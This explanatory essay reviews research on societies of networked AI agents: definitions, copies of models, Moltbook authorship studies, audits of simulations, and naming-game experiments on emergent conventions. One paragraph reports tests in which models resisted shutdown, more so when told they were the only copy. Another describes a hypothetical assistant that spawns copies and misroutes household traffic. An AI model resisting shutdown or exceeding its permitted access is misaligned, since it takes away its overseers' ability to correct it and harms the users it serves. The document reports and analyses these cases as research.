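# Societies of networked thinking machines: culture, religion and conflict

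## The question, and the machines it concerns

A machine society is a lasting population of artificial agents that influence one another and pursue their own goals or those of different owners. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of mostly human text to predict and produce text. Companies already run agents in teams, and agents whose owners don't know each other meet on shared websites. Researchers have therefore begun to ask some of the same questions about machines that sociologists and anthropologists ask about people: whether a population of agents forms conventions and a culture, whether it could have a religion, and what would make its members fight one another or humans. It is also unclear how far findings about human societies apply to machine societies.

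Writers discussed such questions well before there was much to observe. In 2015 the literary agent John Brockman put that year's question to the scientists, philosophers and writers who contributed to his website, Edge. *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) drew 186 responses. "Thinking machine" is the older and wider term, covering any machine able to reason and act, including future ones quite unlike today's agents. Brockman wanted his contributors to consider what these machines might want as well as whether they could think. He asked, "What kind of society would they want to structure for themselves?" He also asked whether it would be separate from human society.

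Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems with the methods of physics and computer science, gave Edge a hopeful answer. He thought that intelligent machines could already learn and evolve without programming, and that they would probably discover the benefits of networking, cooperating and taking others into account. He also expected them to value diversity, because it helps a group innovate and withstand shocks. He preferred that machines evolve their own ethics, since he thought machines driven by human self-interest would not reduce crime or war. But his argument has a gap, because he did not explain how machines would learn to cooperate. Cooperation can be good for a group while each member does better by shirking, so a machine that learns from what benefits it may not learn to cooperate.

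The science writer Matt Ridley (2015), in *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, was more interested in where machine intelligence would lie than in what machines would value. He noted that making a pencil takes thousands of people, none of whom knows how to make one. He argued that humans came to dominate the world because they began to trade and specialise, while Neanderthals, despite their huge brains, remained rare hunter-gatherers until they died out. He expected the connections between machines to matter in the same way.

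Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and its drawbacks, doubted that the machines would have purposes of their own. He thought they would keep doing what their programmers told them to do, and that the danger lay in how mindlessly they did it. His example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which switched on faulty software in August 2012 and took forty-five minutes to find the fault while the program flooded the exchanges with irrational orders. If Carr is right, networked machines are tools, and any conflicts between them are conflicts between their owners. To answer him, anyone who claims that machines form a society has to separate what the agents do from what their operators do.

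### What an agent is

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used products, uses four criteria instead of choosing among the existing definitions. An agent had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It had to pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant that it could reliably use a tool at least three times without help. It also had to be able to change things, for instance through write access to a computer, rather than only converse, and to handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. The index uses words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, with no claim about intention or consciousness. The same caution applies to "want", "believe" and "fight".

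Engineers often use a shorter definition. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop. Software gives the model a text, and the model produces more text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

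An agent's context is the text the model reads at each turn. It includes the agent's instructions, the results of its earlier steps and any messages from other agents. Contexts have a maximum length. In Anthropic's research system, the software cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the lead agent saved its plan to memory at the start. A memory is a file or database that keeps text outside the context so that it can be added back later.

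Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed while an agent works. The agent keeps a new lesson only if the lesson is in its context or stored memory, so agents influence one another almost entirely through text. A habit that one agent picks up from another lasts only as long as the text that carries it, unless a developer later trains a new model on that text.

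### Copies of one model

A developer trains a model once and can then run it any number of times. Copies are agents that run on the same trained model and differ only in their context, but they can still diverge quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets a lead agent start a team of others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each new teammate loads the same project files and receives an opening instruction from the lead, but none of the lead's conversation history. Two copies in one team may therefore have quite different information.

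Human societies have no close counterpart to AIs that copy themselves, and this copying makes it difficult even to count them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. Months later it turns out that some AI in the chain has been routing the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. The seventeen copies are one agent if we count models and seventeen if we count running instances.

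Arbel and colleagues, who are concerned with legal liability, prefer to count agents by their goals. They explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, punishing one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as one agent. By the same reasoning, seventeen copies are one agent if each would accept a loss to itself for a goal they share.

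Evidence on how models behave towards their copies is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by the organisation Palisade Research, whose staff told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The inference seems weak, because the models were told about both their survival and their copies, and either could have had the effect. Most experimenters avoid the problem by counting each running copy, with its own context, as one agent.

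Agents from different companies are often built on related models too. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025 relied on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This fits poorly with Helbing's expectation, because such a population starts with little diversity to value.

### How agents reach one another

The simplest arrangement is a hierarchy, in which a lead agent splits up a question, writes a task for each of several subagents and combines their results. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent started three to five subagents at a time, which could not coordinate with each other.

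Claude Code teams have more channels. Each agent has a mailbox, an ordinary file on the computer, and any teammate can write to any other by name. According to Anthropic's documentation, a message is only text and never includes the sender's history or files. The team can also share a list of tasks. An agent that finishes its work claims the next open task, and the software locks the list's file during the claim so that two agents do not take the same one. The software also marks each message as coming from another agent, and no agent can grant a permission that only the user may give.

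Agents with different owners can meet on forums, where they post, comment and vote. The best-known is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Two agents can also communicate through any file, web page or storage space that both can write to, even if nobody intended it for that purpose.

Connecting agents improves their work on some tasks, which bears on Ridley's claim. With models from 2025, Anthropic found that a strong model leading a team of weaker ones did 90.2% better on an internal research test than the strong model alone. Some of that gain, perhaps most of it, probably came from reading and writing more text. Systems of several agents used about fifteen times as many tokens as ordinary chats, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Engineers also planned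 the agents' division of labour in advance, whereas human exchange developed without such a plan.

### What would make them a society

A team of this kind is not yet a society in any strong sense. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a population of agents must have four properties to count as a society: individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity.

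An agent has an individualised objective if it pursues its own interests or its user's, and can keep doing so when they conflict with the aims of other agents or of the whole system. Agents with the same kind of objective still qualify, such as traders who each want to maximise their own profit. Rules and governance consist of shared limits on what agents may do and see, a way to settle disputes, and consequences for violations. Autonomy means that the agents make the decisions, even if a user sets the general goal. Scale and complexity require a large population whose members interact over time and produce patterns that nobody could infer from the individual members. Lee and colleagues give no figure for "large", but two or three agents negotiating a price are too few.

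One hard case for the definition is a planning agent that hands out programming work to an executor and a reviewer. The agents have different jobs but exist to serve one goal, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole system as a single actor. Anthropic's research system would also count as a single actor. This classification assumes that the agents have no aims beyond the shared goal, which designers cannot guarantee. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memory that no human fully controls. If the members of a team began to protect their own subtasks at the expense of the whole, the team would have moved some way towards a society, even with no change in its design.

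Trading algorithms look more promising at first, because they are numerous, they interact constantly under strict rules, and each seeks profit for its own firm. But many of them only execute strategies that people wrote beforehand, so Lee and colleagues regard them as a society of firms, if they are a society at all. This is Carr's position applied to one kind of machine. Lee and colleagues also describe any collective pattern in such a market as strictly a consequence of human design choices, which seems hasty. Programs with fixed rules can together produce a price crash that no firm designed or wanted, so a pattern can arise from the interaction of machines that do not form a society. If the firms replaced these programs with agents that worked out their own strategies, the same exchange might well pass the test.

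With a popular chatbot the trouble is isolation. Millions of people may talk to copies of one model on the same afternoon, but the copies never meet. They form no lasting relationships and have no influence on one another, so Lee and colleagues exclude them despite their number. (A slow, indirect influence is still possible, through chatbot text that people publish and developers later use for training.)

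The most debatable exclusion is that of agents operating on the open internet. Each gathers information, posts and negotiates for its own user, and many encounter one another. Lee and colleagues say these agents don't form a collective because they lack any shared protocol, norms or means of resolving disputes.

### Whether rules have to come first

Whether that exclusion is right depends on how one reads the requirement of rules. Lee and colleagues write of constraints that the hosting system or platform imposes. Taken literally, this means that a population can be a society only if its host gives it rules, a stricter test than anyone would apply to humans. People pick up and enforce the norms of their communities from an early age, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), and norms can guide behaviour without anyone having codified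 them. Some legal scholars regard norms as an efficient alternative to legal rules, according to the encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011). Lee and colleagues themselves cite Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that governed shared pastures, forests and fisheries by rules they made themselves. Agents may be capable of the beginnings of this. In two incidents in 2026, described in Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), they formed conventions in shared spaces that no one administered for them, though the record does not establish that they punished breaches.

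It seems better to require that the agents share rules which they mostly follow, whoever made them. Under the strict reading, the rules must exist beforehand, so a group of agents could never turn itself into a society, which is one of the more interesting things that might happen. The strict reading does have advantages. An experimenter can see and vary the rules that a platform imposes, and Lee and colleagues want controlled testbeds. Unwritten norms are harder to detect, and a loose requirement might count almost any population whose members interact as a society. But Lee and colleagues themselves come close to the looser requirement when they count norms among the things that the internet agents lack. Under that requirement, researchers would have to observe those agents to find out whether they form a society.

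### Whether one exists yet

Lee and colleagues hold that no full machine society exists yet, and that existing systems show only some of the four properties. A 2023 simulation let its agents act freely, but they were few and had cooperative goals. A larger one in 2025 reached 10,000 agents, but their goals were also cooperative and the designers fixed the rules. Market experiments have given agents competing profit motives, but often included only two agents. Moltbook has enough agents, but outsiders cannot tell from its public traces how much the agents, rather than their users, decide what to post, so the agents' autonomy remains unproven.

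Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, also thinks it is too early to conclude that AI systems have a society, but sees patterns among them that already deserve study. The essay draws on the idea of a social fact from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, which is a regularity, such as a language or a custom, that exists outside any individual and shapes what individuals do. Bülbül proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents, cannot be explained by any single agent's behaviour, and goes on to shape the behaviour of others. Such a pattern could appear in a population that lacks one or more of the four properties, so researchers can look for conventions or conflicts before a full machine society exists.

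### Names for the patterns

In ordinary speech, people do not clearly distinguish several of these patterns. A convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem, as when a group settles on shaking hands rather than bowing and each member does so because the others will. The philosopher David Lewis gave this account in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates it. A norm is a convention that members disapprove of or punish others for breaking. Culture is behaviour and ideas that members pass on socially and that outlast those who began them. The psychologist Susan Blackmore also wrote about the copying of ideas in her answer to Edge. A religion is a shared body of belief and practice, centred on something its followers hold sacred or ultimate, that binds them into a community. Conflict is behaviour in which parties with opposed aims impose costs on each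 other, so two teammates who accidentally overwrite each other's work in the same file have failed to coordinate but are not in conflict.

A group pattern is emergent if it arises from interaction, no one instructed the members to produce it, and no member already showed it alone. This is hard to establish among copies of one model. If seventeen copies all greet each other in the same way, they may have settled on the greeting together, or each may have already learned it in training.

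## Telling a group's own behaviour from imitation and human direction

Many agents may behave alike for any of three reasons. The model may be reproducing human text, in which case each agent would have done the same on its own. A person may have prompted or scripted the behaviour. Or the behaviour may have arisen from the agents' interaction, and it is emergent only in this third case.

To test for imitation, researchers run the same agents with the same model and instructions but no messages from one another. If these isolated agents choose a particular greeting, for example, as often as the connected ones do, interaction had no effect on that choice. To test for human direction, researchers trace the behaviour to its origin, looking for a person's intervention in the agents' instructions and the software's logs or, failing those, in indirect signs such as the timing of posts. To test for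 interaction, they run the population again with its links cut, to see whether the pattern needs contact at all, or shuffled, to see whether it depends on particular contacts. Shuffling changes who reads whom but not how much the agents read and write.

No single test is enough. A pattern that disappears once researchers cut the links between agents may still be one person's doing, if that person controls the account that all the others read. Some patterns, such as quarrels, need a partner, so researchers testing an agent alone would have to give it prepared messages to answer. The explanations can also combine, as when a person starts a joke that agents then pass on by themselves, so it helps to ask separately how a pattern began and how it spread.

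In laboratory experiments where agents are asked to agree on names for things, the experimenters control both the agents' instructions and the links between them. Researchers studying Moltbook cannot rerun it, so they have had to approximate such experiments from records.

### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit and is divided into topic communities called submolts, but only agents are supposed to post. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives an agent a lasting identity and a schedule. The owner sets up the agent and claims it through a social media account. The agent then sends its posts directly to the site's servers, using a secret key that identifies it.

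*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the software wakes an agent at intervals known as heartbeats, which on Moltbook are at least four hours apart. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. It can also reply immediately if another agent mentions it.

Owners shape their agents mainly through text files, which describe the agent's personality and beliefs, set its posting rules and carry its memory from one session to the next. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens such an agent to a programmable persona rather than an independent actor. This seems right for an agent whose owner has specified its opinions, and less so for one whose owner wrote two lines and left the rest to the model. Owners can also tell an agent at any time to post a particular message. The site also gives agents an instruction file that suggests what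 to post, such as a request for "advice on a tricky problem".

Anyone who had an agent's key could also post in its name without using the agent. Within days of the launch, the security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to the public, exposing about 1.5 million keys. The database also showed that roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or about 88 agents per account. The operators took the site offline on 31 January and reset every key. In February they added a test designed to let AIs through and keep humans out, but such a test cannot stop a person from telling an agent what to write.

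### Who wrote the posts

Ning Li made the most ambitious attempt to separate posts that people directed from posts that agents made by themselves. Li reasoned that an agent left alone posts at the regular intervals of its heartbeat, while a person intervenes at odd times. Li collected 226,938 posts from the first fourteen days and calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours has the same average gap but scores more than 1.5.

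Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times that Li required. Li classified the 15.3% of these that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. None of the themes began with an agent that Li classified as autonomous. Talk of machine consciousness, the mock religion Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with irregular posters. The first manifesto against humans came from an agent in the middle range, but such manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the shutdown, and Li takes this as a sign that people had been sustaining them. The agents' references to "my human" came from the site's list of suggestions. The origin of the supposed secret languages remained unclear.

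Li had no accounts of known authorship on which to check the method. An agent's timing was also not related to how promotional its posts were or to its owner's profile, so the case for the method rests on the shutdown. Li's account of the shutdown is inconsistent. Li says in one place that irregular posters returned first, making up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours, and in another that agents on a heartbeat resume before their owners do. The reset of the keys does not show which claim is right, because owners of both kinds of agent had to log in again. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Li gives it as 44 hours but the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart.

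A more basic problem is that regular posting does not show that an agent decided anything, since a simple script can also post regularly. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a four-hour heartbeat. Irregular posting is just as ambiguous, since an agent running on a laptop that its owner closes at night will have irregular gaps without anyone prompting it.

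I would therefore take 54.8% as the share of irregular posters; the share directed by humans is unknown. Li also takes the sophistication of the first consciousness post and the absurd humour of the Crustafarian one as signs of a human author, but language models write both kinds of text easily. The tracing supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown any of the famous themes began with an agent acting on its own, and that in at least one case the words came from the site itself. How the themes spread afterwards is a separate question.

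### Institutions within days

Much of Moltbook's reputation as a new society comes from what its agents talked about. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed a public archive of the site's first nine days, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched the text for keywords in ten categories. Governance had the most mentions with 99,952, followed by the economy with 99,379, while religion had 19,988. By their measure, the language of group identity dominated the first two days, when agents were introducing themselves, and talk of governance and the economy dominated from the fifth day. They concluded that the agents had spontaneously developed the institutions of human societies in three to five days rather than millennia.

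Keyword counts are not enough to support that conclusion. An agent that writes "we should vote on this" has mentioned governance, but there may be no vote, office or rule that anyone follows. Counts can also mislead, as when the team's search for cryptocurrency matched 55.5% of posts, largely because the name of the site's token, MOLT, is also part of the site's name. Imitation alone could explain the vocabulary, since human forums are full of politics, trade and religion. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or repeating patterns from their training.

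Their doubts about whether the agents were really social come from different evidence, the record of who answered whom. Only 4.1% of the links between agents ran in both directions. Most comments (88.8%) responded directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no conversation went more than four replies deep. About half of the comments were exact duplicates of others. Half of the communities that had any posts lasted less than two hours. The quarter of agents that wrote most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than the quarter ranked just below them. Some agents (13.7%) showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, which suggest that one owner was running several of them.

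The two findings are compatible. The agents produced the language of institutions without much of the repeated contact through which people keep institutions going. Zhang and colleagues call this an "illusion of sociality".

It is harder to say how much of the illusion is due to the agents themselves. An agent that wakes every few hours and reads the latest posts has little occasion to return to an old conversation. Shallow threads may therefore reflect OpenClaw's schedule more than any limit of the models, and changing the software might deepen them. Zhang and colleagues also compared Moltbook with published figures for Reddit rather than with a matched sample of human discussion. *Frame Entrepreneurs* lacks a matched human sample too, and describes this as its most important limitation.

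### Whether the agents changed one another

Agents that talk in shallow threads could still influence one another, for instance by reading widely and picking up each other's ideas. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for this influence directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any change from its own drift or outside events. Their data run from the site's launch to 8 February and contain 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments. The site had more than two million registered agents by then, but only 38,830 had written any of these posts.

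The team converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The average meaning of each day's posts soon became nearly constant. Individual posts remained very different from one another, so the population was not converging on a few topics. For each agent with at least ten posts, the team also compared the earlier half with the later half. Most agents changed little, the most active changed least, and they were as likely to move away from the population's average as towards it.

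Two further measures come closest to a test with shuffled links. The first tests whether agents respond to votes. The team took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most popular 30% and the least popular 30%, and compared them with the agent's next ten posts. Their score, net progress, is the increase in distance from the unpopular posts minus the increase in distance from the popular ones, so a positive score means the agent has followed its audience. The scores centred on zero and looked almost the same after the team randomly reassigned the votes within each set of ten.

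The other measure tests whether agent A's posts come to resemble agent B's after A comments on a post by B. The team compared the twenty posts A wrote before the comment with the twenty it wrote afterwards. They did the same for a random same-day post that A had not commented on, because a news event could make everyone's posts more alike without any influence between them. Again the change in resemblance centred on zero and was much the same in both cases.

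The population also did not develop lasting leaders or shared points of reference. The agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. When the team published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or the most notable posts, only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

These results count against the idea that putting many agents on one site is enough to make them a society, but they do not show that agents can't influence one another. An agent can learn from votes only if its software puts them into its context or memory. If the software leaves them out, that design explains the result of the vote test. Embeddings of whole posts are also too coarse to detect a new greeting or slang term. The team did not run any agents alone or check which accounts were really agents, and if people prompted many of the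 posts, the results partly reflect people's inertia.

Researchers have opposite explanations for thousands of posts that were commands to create units of a cryptocurrency token. Li and colleagues call the posts spontaneous and see them as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly when an incentive rewards it. Zhang and colleagues found one identical command 2,411 times under 136 names and attribute it to owners running groups of puppet accounts. The average of almost eighteen copies per name looks more like scripted posting than imitation. Agents outside those groups may still have copied what they saw. Li and colleagues removed all posts repeated word for word more than a thousand times, so their data are not much help in settling this.

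Ning Li found that in threads started by irregular posters, average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 in the second level of replies. In threads started by regular posters, it fell from 67 to 38. Li concludes that human influence fades quickly as agents respond to one another. But only 267 threads were deep enough to include, and the length of a reply is weak evidence of whose ideas are in it.

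### Moltbook since its first weeks

Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed on 10 March 2026 to buy Moltbook. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the site's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running, but most of the detailed research covers only its first two weeks, when the share of spam and the number of curious humans were probably unusual.

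*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) uses the largest dataset, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. Many of the statistics resemble those of human forums. A few agents and posts account for much of the activity and popularity, and attention to a post fades with time in a similar way. Unlike on human forums, upvotes increase less than proportionally with the size of a discussion. De Marzo and colleagues regard the similarities as emergent, but these patterns alone cannot distinguish a group's own behaviour from imitation or human direction. A handful of scripted accounts would also make activity very unequal, and a ranking system that promotes popular posts would make them more popular still, whether people or agents wrote them.

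### An audit of 576 simulations

Researchers who write the instructions for a simulation need not wonder whether an outsider intervened, but they may direct the agents without meaning to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version dated September 2026, audited 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. The agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, and have a memory. Their instructions should not push them towards the expected result (minimal control), and they should not be able to tell what the study is about (unawareness). The researchers should compare the results with data on real people (realism). Only 14 of the simulations met all six requirements.

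A language model's training data includes accounts of the classic experiments of social science, so if it recognises one, it may reproduce the published result. The auditors gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer what the study was about. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier review of 39 papers with older models. The auditors think the problem grows as models improve, which is plausible, although the two sets of papers also differ.

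The models also classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards an outcome. This figure is less certain, because the models' agreement with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to flag harmless descriptions of an agent's personality.

More telling are the five experiments that the auditors ran again, all chosen because they had apparent flaws and published code:

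| Experiment | What the auditors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents that believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Share of "balanced" groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Passing a message down a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
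| Following the majority | Replaced a tally of the others' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents still gathered most of the friends |

The second experiment tests a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, later extended by others, that people avoid certain unstable combinations of friends and enemies, such as having two friends who are enemies of each other. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning and adjusted their relationships to fit it. In the new version, an agent whose two friends were enemies usually remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both. When the auditors applied their changes one at a time, making the agents interact had almost no effect, while hiding the purpose of the study lowered the share of balanced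 groups by 26 percentage points. This is good evidence of imitation, because the group effect depended on the models recognising a textbook case.

The original figure was already unimpressive. If every pair in a group of three chose between friendship and enmity by tossing a coin, five of the eight possible outcomes, or 62.5%, would count as balanced.

The auditors write that effects often vanished or reversed, but one only shrank, as a third of the agents still believed the fake news. The friendship network held up under the stricter design, so a flawed experiment may still have found a real effect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), by other researchers, tested simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and of echo chambers on four models and found that small, incidental changes to the design could have large effects on the outcome.

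The audit examines the use of agents as stand-ins for people, and it states that its principles do not apply to studies of machine collectives in their own right. One of those principles is that agents need varied profiles. A crowd of identical agents is a poor model of a town, but it may be a good example of a machine society, since many real agents are copies. Data on humans are also unnecessary if nobody claims that the machines resemble humans.

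Two of the requirements still apply here, regardless of what the auditors intended. If the instructions tell agents to be biased, their bias is human direction. If the agents recognise the experiment, their behaviour may be imitation. Among the simulations of norms, institutions and culture that gave enough information to judge, 60% avoided steering the agents, but only 40% kept them from recognising the experiment. Anyone who wants to cite such a simulation as evidence of machine culture should first check that it meets both requirements.

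### Human culture is imitation too

Defenders of machine culture can object that the test for imitation is unfair. People copy their languages, manners and religions from parents, neighbours and books, and nobody concludes that a child who learned to shake hands by watching adults has no culture. Agents that copy human text may be acquiring culture in the same way.

The objection is right about content. A custom does not have to be original to belong to a group. If agents took a greeting from human text, taught it to newcomers and kept it up because the others did, its human origin would not make it any less theirs. By that standard, critics cannot dismiss talk of governance or religion on Moltbook merely because humans discussed these subjects first.

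But the objection blurs the difference between copying from a common source and copying from one another. A thousand people who have read the same novel can all quote its first line, even if they have never met. Likewise, a thousand copies of a model may produce the same creed because each learned about creeds in training. In that case, the creed comes from the model, and the agents would still produce it if they had no contact with each other. Human culture passes between people, and Li and colleagues found almost none of that kind of influence between agents on Moltbook.

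The objection also doesn't help with posts that a person ordered. A machine that posts what a person tells it to does not share in the group's culture by doing so, however well it uses the group's language.

One could also count training as cultural transmission, from the people who wrote the text to the model. That seems reasonable, but inheriting human culture doesn't show that the agents have a culture of their own. Evidence of that is easiest to look for where human text gives no reason to prefer one option over another, such as in the choice of an arbitrary name for an object. If separate groups of copies settle on different names, their shared training cannot explain the difference.

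## How shared conventions form without a plan

Researchers give a population of agents a list of letters to use as arbitrary names, let the agents meet in pairs, and see whether they all settle on the same letter. This is the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in the 1990s to study how a population could come to share words that nobody had chosen for it.

### The naming game, step by step

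A program picks two agents at random. Each chooses a name from the list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers what it chose, what its partner chose and what they scored, and then the program picks the next pair. The program doesn't reward agreement across the whole population.

Suppose four agents, A to D, can choose between the names Q and M. An agent with no memories tosses a coin. After that, it picks the name that occurs most often in its memory, counting both its own choices and its partners'. If there is a tie, it picks the name its latest partner chose.

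| Meeting | Choices | Score | Next choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Q and M | −50 each | A: M, B: Q |
| C and D | M and M | +100 each | C: M, D: M |
| A and C | M and M | +100 each | A: M, C: M |
| B and D | Q and M | −50 each | B: M, D: M |

After four meetings, all the agents will choose M, and they will keep choosing it because every further meeting adds only M to their memories. None of them was trying to establish a common name. If C and D had both happened to start with Q, the same four meetings would have led everyone to Q.

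The agents need to remember more than their last meeting. If each agent kept the name it had used when the two matched and took its partner's when they didn't, two agents who disagreed would swap names, and the number of agents using M would never change.

### Language models play the game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. Each copy usually had ten letters to choose from and could remember its last five meetings. The researchers asked each copy which letter "Player 1" should pick to maximise its own points in a game with "Player 2", without mentioning a population or a change of partners. They also shuffled the list of letters each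 time so that no letter could benefit from its position.

Populations of every model reached a consensus. The three newer models did so by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. Each round had as many meetings as there were agents. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds. Populations that could choose from all 26 letters also reached a consensus, but always on A, which single agents already preferred by a wide margin, so that choice came from the model. The main experiments left A out.

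Without A, different runs ended with different letters, though some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the team reduced the list to Q and M. They tested single agents with empty memories, ran 40 populations of each model, and then tried to overturn the established letter:

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
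|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the models had a statistically significant preference when tested alone, but M won every run for two of the models. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence for it is weak in Claude's case, where the split was 26 to 14. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

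The team traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the first few meetings. After one meeting, an agent almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, whichever letter it was. The bias appeared after two mismatches, when an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This lean towards M made M more common, so agents matched on it more often and were more likely to keep it.

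The bias is therefore a property of the model, but it appears only when an agent has a certain kind of history. A developer who tested the agent with an empty memory would miss it, but could find it by giving a single agent invented histories, which is essentially how the team did. Interaction between agents produces those histories and turns a small bias into a unanimous choice.

### Overturning a convention

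The last two columns of the table show the critical mass, the smallest committed minority that can overturn an established convention. The team started with a population that had only seen one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. Everyone else switched if there were enough of these committed agents. Otherwise the population stayed mixed, because the committed agents never gave in.

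The critical mass of committed agents varied from 2% to 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, but for machines the threshold evidently depends on the model and on which convention is being challenged. Claude's threshold was the same for both conventions, which fits its weak preference for M.

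These numbers also depend on the experiment's design. For most models, the team counted a convention as overturned only if the switch happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the team ran each test with these agents only three times.

Even so, a low critical mass would matter wherever one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, where one account could register dozens of agents, one owner could easily supply a committed minority. The owner would still need the other agents to try to match one another, and nothing on Moltbook rewards matching the way the naming game does.

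### Why the winner can be unpredictable

It can be certain that one name will win but uncertain which, because early luck can become permanent. A Pólya urn is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. On each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain three red balls and one blue, two of each, or one red and three blue. The share of red eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws have the most influence on where.

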